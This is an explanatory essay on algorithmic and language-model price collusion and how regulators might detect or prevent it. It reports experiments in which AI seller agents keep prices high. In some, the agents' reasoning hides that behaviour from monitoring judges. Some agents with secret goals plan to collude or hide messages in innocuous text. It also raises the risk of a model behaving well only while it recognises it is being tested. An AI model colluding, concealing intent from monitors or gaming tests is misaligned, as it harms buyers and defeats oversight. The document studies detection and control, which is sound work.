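The researchers calculated the equilibria at 101 levels of transparency. They also simulated populations that started with random mixtures of the eight programs, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

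| Caution | Similar behaviour blurred | Similar code blurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in full defection, except in three narrow ranges, where they cycled without settling. With a caution of 0.8 and similar behaviour blurred, all populations defected at a transparency of 0.47 and all cooperated at 0.48.

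Some of the outcomes depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs have to be, and the table is based on one possible answer. Under the other answer, populations still mostly cooperated at full transparency (95.9% of 1,000), but there was no longer a single threshold, because full cooperation was also possible in some separate ranges of low transparency. Full defection was also an equilibrium at every transparency level in the table, so the effect of transparency depends on how owners choose their programs. Duclaux and colleagues expect language models to show the same pattern, but eight hand-written programs are weak evidence for that. The experiments do make it plausible that programs can condition their behavior on each other with much less than the full code.

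### What an intervention can find

Suppose two sellers run the same program and both charge 12 in a one-week market. An inspector then changes something about A. B's resulting price depends on what kind of program they started with:

| Change | Copies that don't read code | Two CliqueBots | Two DupocBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override A's price with 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Replace A's program with "always 8" before B runs | 12 | 8 | 8 |
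| Add a comment to A's program | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Change the source of both copies to "always 8" | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Overriding A's price reveals nothing in any column, because B's price depends on A's program, not on what A charges. Replacing A's program (a "pre-policy intervention" in causal games) exposes both kinds of program that read code. It doesn't expose copies that merely have the information that they are copies, unless the inspector also updates B's information.

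MacDermott and colleagues draw the copies' dilemma in two ways that explain the difference. In the first diagram, the source code is a common cause of two installed programs, and altering one installation does not change the other. In the second, the intervention changes what the source code does wherever it runs, so both copies change. An inspector can approximate the second intervention by editing the shared source, as in the last row. This shows only that the sellers share a program, not that the program takes this into account. To test whether it does, the inspector still has to tell the unchanged program that its rival runs something else.

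A rule against this dependence could extend noninterference by requiring a seller's price to stay the same when the rival's program text changes. Two runs would be enough to show that a CliqueBot breaks the rule. The rule would also prohibit a seller from reading its rival's code only to predict prices and compete better. That seems a small loss, since sellers can compete without reading each other's source code. A ban on using rivals' prices, by contrast, would take away information sellers need to estimate demand.

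### Giving the code to the inspector alone

An inspector needs the programs to run these tests. If the sellers publish them, they also give each other the code that CliqueBot and DupocBot need to read. The obvious solution is to show the code only to the inspector, and a theorem by Duclaux and colleagues supports it. If each owner can always make its program act differently without changing what the other program observes, neither program can reward or punish the other for what it really does. The only stable outcomes in which owners don't randomise are then those of the ordinary game. In the one-week book market, this means both sellers charge 8. Sellers who meet every week could still punish price cuts, because they only need to see each other's prices to do so.

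A rule that keeps code secret would also have to forbid voluntary disclosure, because owners of DupocBots gain by showing their programs to each other. The US certificate for government bidders already covers communication with competitors about methods of calculating a bid. But two sellers who use the same public software already have each other's code. Each program then needs only the information that its rival is a copy, so the rule would also have to keep the identity of each seller's supplier secret.

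The inspector's findings can also leak and help the agents cooperate. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that inspect each other and attach the records to a signed statement, which predicts that both will cooperate but contains no promise or penalty. If each institution's policy is to cooperate once it is confident that the other will, reading the records is enough to make the prediction come true. A regulator who published detailed reports on pricing programs might accidentally help them cooperate in the same way. It would be much safer to publish only a certificate that A's price doesn't depend on B's program or prices. If A were committed to a price of 12, B's owner would earn 6 by charging 8, so the certificate gives B no reason to keep its price high.

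An inspector who has all the code may still be unable to predict what the programs will do. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They state, as an easy exercise, that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates. But Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a long enough search, it defects against every opponent. Any proof that the program will defect also proves "if it cooperates, the opponent defects", because the program never cooperates. Finding that proof makes the program defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among their twelve main programs. The other nine depend on the unsolved question about proof lengths. Commercial pricing programs are far longer than these, although few are likely to search for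 proofs about their rivals.

An inspector who tests a program without reading it has the opposite problem, because the owner can change how the program behaves on any input outside the test. In Duclaux and colleagues' theorem, this freedom stops rivals from trusting each other.

A regret audit doesn't require the programs' code, so the auditor can't leak it. The audit could catch two DupocBots that charge 12, because each passes up the profit it could make by undercutting the other. But it needs a very long record of sales, and programs that read each other's code can keep prices high from the first week.

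## Language-model agents told not to collude

An independence requirement for a seller that runs on a language model can be an ordinary sentence, such as "do not collude". It doesn't have to be turned into a formula or a reward first, because the model has already learned roughly what the words mean from human writing. In experiments so far, the sentence alone has been unreliable. In one experiment it made no clear difference on average, and in another it was followed by higher prices.

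### Sellers with no prohibition

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer started this line of research in 2024 with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. According to Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), they had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in the logit market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The prompt told each agent to maximise long-run profit, and the agent could see recent prices and short notes it had written to itself. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level without any communication between the agents. Innocuous changes to the prompt's wording affected how far prices rose, and in their notes the agents expressed concern about price wars. Q-learning sellers need hundreds of thousands of periods to reach such prices, so the objection that algorithms learn to collude too slowly to matter doesn't apply to language models.

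Lee extended the experiment to four sellers and four models, the cheapest from each of four companies. The sellers in a market either all used the same model, split evenly between two models, or each used a different one. Lee ran each of the 11 possible combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The prompt neither encouraged nor forbade collusion. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

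| Model running all four sellers | Average price | Collusion Index | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | Close to monopoly profit in 17 of 20 runs |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | Close to monopoly profit in 16 runs, stuck at 3.00 in the other four |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | Close to competitive profit in half the runs |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | Drifted far above the monopoly price in 14 runs |

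The index is negative because the GPT sellers charged so much that they lost customers and earned less than competitive sellers would have, so it doesn't indicate competition. Something similar happened in the four Gemini runs that stuck at 3.00, the price every Gemini seller chose in its first period. Each seller in those runs earned less than half the competitive profit while describing a stable cooperative equilibrium in its notes.

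Mixing models didn't reliably make markets more competitive. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. The market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, more than either model reached in a single-model market, while the market with one seller of each model averaged 0.02. Buying models from different suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee independent pricing. These were the companies' cheapest models, though, and stronger ones may behave differently.

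In the two-and-two markets, the model that kept prices high tended to gain less from them. Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average against DeepSeek sellers, which charged 1.79. That six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller a profit advantage worth 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Across all six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than any partner, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee reports the same order for the market with all four models, although Claude came slightly ahead of DeepSeek there. Lee warns that a liability rule aimed at the firm that led prices up would fall on the firm that gained least, while a rule aimed at the firm that gained most would fall on one that never raised its price.

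It is also unclear how much these prices depended on punishment. Gemini and Claude sellers responded to about half of new undercuts in the first 30 periods by cutting their own prices, but to only about one in five later. A forced-cut test in a settled market would therefore often find no retaliation, although a regret audit would still show that each seller could have gained by undercutting.

### A prohibition with and without fines

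In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a written prohibition on collusion. Two firms compete in a *Cournot* market for two goods, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The design follows a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. The price of each good was 100 minus half of its total output.

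With those numbers, when the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheap good and 27 of its expensive one, and both goods sell for about 63. If they instead divide the market, with each making 60 units of its cheap good and none of the other, both goods sell for 70 and each firm's profit per round rises from about 1,444 to 1,800.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions:

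- **No rule.** The prompt tells each firm to maximise profit.
- **Written rule.** The prompt also contains a fixed text that forbids collusion and market division. Breaking the rule has no consequences.
- **Enforced rule.** A monitoring program watches output and market shares. It can warn a firm, fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit (with a minimum of $200), or suspend it from the market. Before each round, the firms receive a notice about their status, the penalties and how to recover.

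For each run, they measured how concentrated the supply of each good was, using the Herfindahl index of the firms' shares. They also measured how far each firm specialised in one good, by dividing the standard deviation of its output across the two goods by the mean. They compared both measures with their values in the competitive equilibrium and sorted runs into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run is in tier 4 if, for example, specialisation is more than 150% above its competitive level.

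Three models ran the firms, alone and in mixed pairs. Each of the six configurations had 15 runs per condition.

| | No rule | Written rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier, all 90 runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Share of runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average tier, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average tier, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average tier, two Gemini 2.5 Flash firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

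The written rule had no reliable effect overall. The score fell for Grok-4 Fast and rose for GPT-5 Mini, but each figure comes from 15 runs, so some of this could be chance. The enforced rule lowered the score in all six configurations.

The researchers explain the difference with a condition for deterrence:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that the evidence leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is what a firm gains per round by colluding. In Lin's market, dividing the goods gains each firm about 356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 costs 630, so it deters a firm that expects the fine at least 56% of the time. Under the written rule, S is zero, which is not the case for the certificates that human bidders sign. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) note in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that such a certificate doesn't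 physically stop bidders from talking to each other, but makes it easier to prosecute them if they do.

The threat of fines didn't make the firms comply from the start. The monitor issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the fines and the notices, which gave firms regular feedback and guidance on how to recover. Sending the same notices without taking any money would show how much the fines added.

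### Independence on paper, market shares in practice

One of the monitor's rules requires each firm to "choose quantities independently". The monitor can't observe independence, so it looks for four patterns in the market data: firms changing output together, firms' outputs staying close to each other, high concentration and high specialisation. The researchers also base their score on concentration and specialisation.

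These measures can misrepresent what buyers pay. Lin's firms often settled at about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If each good has 80 units from one firm and 5 from its rival, the price is 57.5, below the competitive benchmark of 63. Specialisation is more than 200% above its competitive level, so the run would count as severe collusion even though buyers pay less.

The score can also miss collusion. Suppose each firm agrees to make only 25 units of each good. The price rises to 75 and each firm earns 1,500, more than it would by competing. But the score is zero because the firms have equal shares and neither specialises. The monitor might still detect that their outputs stay close together.

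The fall in the average tier therefore shows that sanctions made firms share each good more evenly, but it doesn't measure how much buyers gained. Average total profit was 16% lower under the enforced rule than with no rule. Lower prices could explain the difference, but fines also reduce profit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

### When "avoid collusion" raises prices

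*Institutional AI* measured market division, while *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) measured prices and found a worse result for a written prohibition. Its two sellers ran on a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They competed for 300 periods in the two-seller logit market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Their histories began with a round of prices close to the competitive one.

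| Instruction | Average price | Collusion Index |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit, but avoid intentional and tacit collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a description of how cartels work | 2.07 | 0.01 |
| Maximise profit, with fines set by a copy of the same model | 1.64 | 0.39 |

Under the prohibition, the sellers earned less because they priced badly, and buyers paid more than when the prompt told the sellers to collude, even though the prohibition worked according to the index. The paper suggests that the extra text made this small model less rational, and reports that similar prompts worked better with GPT-5.4. The result may therefore apply more to weak models than to written prohibitions in general.

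The wording of the instruction may also contribute. A seller can follow "never charge above 10" directly, but to follow "avoid collusion" it must work out how an independent seller would price. An instruction to choose the most profitable price assuming the rival won't react would be more specific, and an auditor could check compliance by measuring regret.

Fines had little effect here, unlike in the Cournot experiment. They were usually a few percent of profit, while Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues started at 35%. The markets and models also differ, but a seller has little reason to give up a large gain to avoid a small fine.

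### Replaying a run without the messages

Whoever imposes a fine has to decide what counts as a breach. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* drops the causal condition from its definition of collusion, leaving only the conditions that at least two agents communicated and that all of them took a harmful action, even if they would have taken it anyway. This removes most of the requirement that the agents' decisions depend on each other. Observing past actions counts as communicating, so any two sellers who can see each other's prices meet the communication condition. Two booksellers who both charge 12 out of habit would be colluding, and so would two who both charge 12 and whose managers had talked only about football.

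The paper mentions *Granger causality* as a possible replacement, which would require past messages to help predict later harmful actions. A monitor can check this from records alone, but a common cause can produce the same pattern. If one manager mentions the reading list on the phone and both then raise their prices because the list increases demand, the call predicts the price rise but doesn't cause it.

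Software agents offer a better option, because a monitor can often restart them from a saved point:

1. Save everything each agent had received just before the message.
2. Restart the agents from there many times with the original message, and many times with a harmless one in its place.
3. Let the agents write all later messages afresh, so that no reply to the deleted message remains.
4. Compare how often the harmful action follows.

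If the same decision follows in 18 of 20 replays with the message and 6 of 20 without it, the message clearly matters. The replays still don't show what would have happened in the original run without the message, because a language model's output is partly random. If a phone call and a text message would each have been enough to produce the decision, deleting only one changes nothing, so the monitor should also try deleting both. A seller always has some price, so the monitor would replace the rival's price with a dummy one rather than delete it, as in a noninterference test.

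Replays of this kind are practical in a simulation. The researchers who wrote the definition say that they could run them on their own main set of tests and plan to do so. The researchers who tested the DeepSeek sellers used similar replays to find the decisions that most affected later profits. They restarted ten runs from each of the 300 periods and simulated ten continuations each time. In a real market, a monitor could replay the sellers' programs but would have to simulate the customers.

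### Plans that agents don't carry out

Another way to measure the effect of communication is to add a channel and see what changes. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this with teams of agents that were supposed to cooperate on tasks such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients. They gave some team members a private channel, then used a language model to check the conversations for collusion and a regret measure to check the actions.

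Regret here is the amount by which a group's choices lower the *team's* score, compared with what the team achieves in normal operation. In an audit of sellers, a seller's calibrated regret is instead the profit that seller missed.

Most of the 19 models showed some tendency to collude when two agents had a private channel, even though nobody had suggested a secret goal. Nakamura and colleagues also gave some agents a secret goal. In a simulated classroom, one of these agents proposed pushing the others towards the heavy work of making posters while it played a prank on the teacher.

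The agents often made a plan like this but then chose actions that didn't carry it out, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They suggest that the cause may have been poor coordination, an infeasible plan or safeguards. In these cases, a monitor that reads only messages would overestimate the damage. Monitoring only actions would miss the failed plans and might mistake incompetence for collusion, since a team can also lose points through bad work.

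US price-fixing law would give most weight to the plan, because an agreement to fix prices is illegal whether or not it works. That makes sense for people, who rarely make such agreements without intending to keep them. The conversation is weaker evidence of harm when agents' plans often have no effect on what they do. It could still be a useful warning, because a plan that failed once may succeed later.

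### What the reasoning and the activations reveal

Sellers also do the reverse, keeping prices high while their written reasoning gives no sign of it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tests for this by altering the DeepSeek sellers' *activations*, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers collected the 50 decisions that most increased expected future profits and the 50 that most reduced them. From the activations behind these decisions, they calculated a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers that they could add to or subtract from the model's activations while it wrote.

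The strongest steering towards competition brought the average price to 1.49 and the Collusion Index to 0.01, while the strongest steering towards collusion raised them to 1.77 and 0.78. A copy of the same model, acting as a judge, read the sellers' reasoning and estimated the probability that they were colluding. Its average estimate stayed between 32% and 34% at every steering strength. The researchers repeated the test with seven judge models, and none of their estimates tracked the change in behaviour.

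This shows that a model's behaviour can change a great deal without its reasoning looking any more or less collusive to a judge. The reasoning of ordinary sellers may still be useful evidence, since the researchers had altered these models internally, and telling the sellers to collude did visibly change what they wrote. The judge also did somewhat better on the simpler question of whether a seller was going to raise its price. Its estimate tended to increase with the strength of the steering (a correlation of 0.77 across seven strengths), though only from about 50% to 54%.

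A monitor with access to the agents' activations could try to detect collusion from them directly. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that scores each agent based on its activations. The training data come from committees of four agents that vote on 50 questions. In half of the runs, the researchers tell some members to steer the vote towards a worse option and let them confer privately before the vote. To decide whether a group is colluding, the monitor can use the highest score, the gap between the two highest and the two lowest scores, or one of three other combinations.

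The paper reports accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For all four models tested, the probe reached 1.00 on committee votes in subject areas it hadn't been trained on. In a card game where agents hid messages in innocent-looking text, the best method for each model scored at least 0.99. Results were weaker on tasks with a different structure, such as sabotaging code reviews. When the researchers set the threshold on one model so that only 1% of honest runs would raise an alarm, the best method caught 38% of the collusive ones.

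Collusion was even harder to detect when nobody had told the agents to collude. In the test, two agents reviewed each other's work, but a software fault stopped them from sending each other enough of it for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. The best detection method scored 0.73, another scored 0.64, and the other three did no better than guessing. Reading the transcripts would have helped even less, because the agents expressed an intention to collude in only two of the 229 rounds.

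One explanation is that the probe had partly learned to recognise agents with secret instructions, which these reviewers didn't have. Another is that many of the 229 rounds weren't collusion. The paper's definition requires at least two agents to act harmfully, but one careless approval was enough for a round to count. The researchers say they can't yet tell deliberate collusion from poor judgement. Replaying the rounds without the reviewers' earlier messages would help to distinguish between these explanations.

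### Testing sellers before they enter a market

The steering experiment also suggests a way to make sellers compete. The same method worked in markets with three sellers and with prices 3.2 or 10 times as high. The original set of decisions also produced effective steering vectors for Qwen-3 models, except the smallest, which priced badly even without steering. Steering only some sellers helped less.

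That is encouraging, but the main experiments began close to the competitive price, so a vector that merely made sellers reluctant to raise prices would also have kept prices there. A harder test would be to start the sellers at 1.90 and check whether they lower their prices.

The certification paper argues that firms should have to show that a reasoning model prices competitively in simulations before they use it to make market decisions, so regulators wouldn't rely on steering alone. The tests would be secret and change often. Passing would require prices close to the competitive level, so the sellers that earned little by charging 2.07 would fail. The certificate would apply to a fixed prompt template, and changing the prompt, retraining the model or altering its activations would void it.

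This is close to Harrington's idea of testing pricing programs in simulated markets, but the test covers only the outcome, not how the seller reaches it. A certified seller could still react to everything its rivals do, so the certificate wouldn't establish independence, though that seems acceptable if the purpose is to protect buyers. The certificate's value also depends on sellers behaving the same way after the test, and the paper warns that a model might recognise the test and compete only while it lasts.

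Enforcement would also need a way to identify the certified seller. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy an agent or change it slightly at almost no cost, so it is hard to say when it has become a different agent. A strict rule would require a new test after every update, but relaxing it would let firms change a seller's behaviour after it had passed.

The proposal also calls for testing each model against a varied set of rivals. Lee's results support this, since Gemini and Claude sellers came closer to monopoly profit together than either did with copies of itself. But a regulator couldn't test every combination. With 20 models to choose from, a market of four sellers has 8,855 possible combinations, and varying the prompts would add more.
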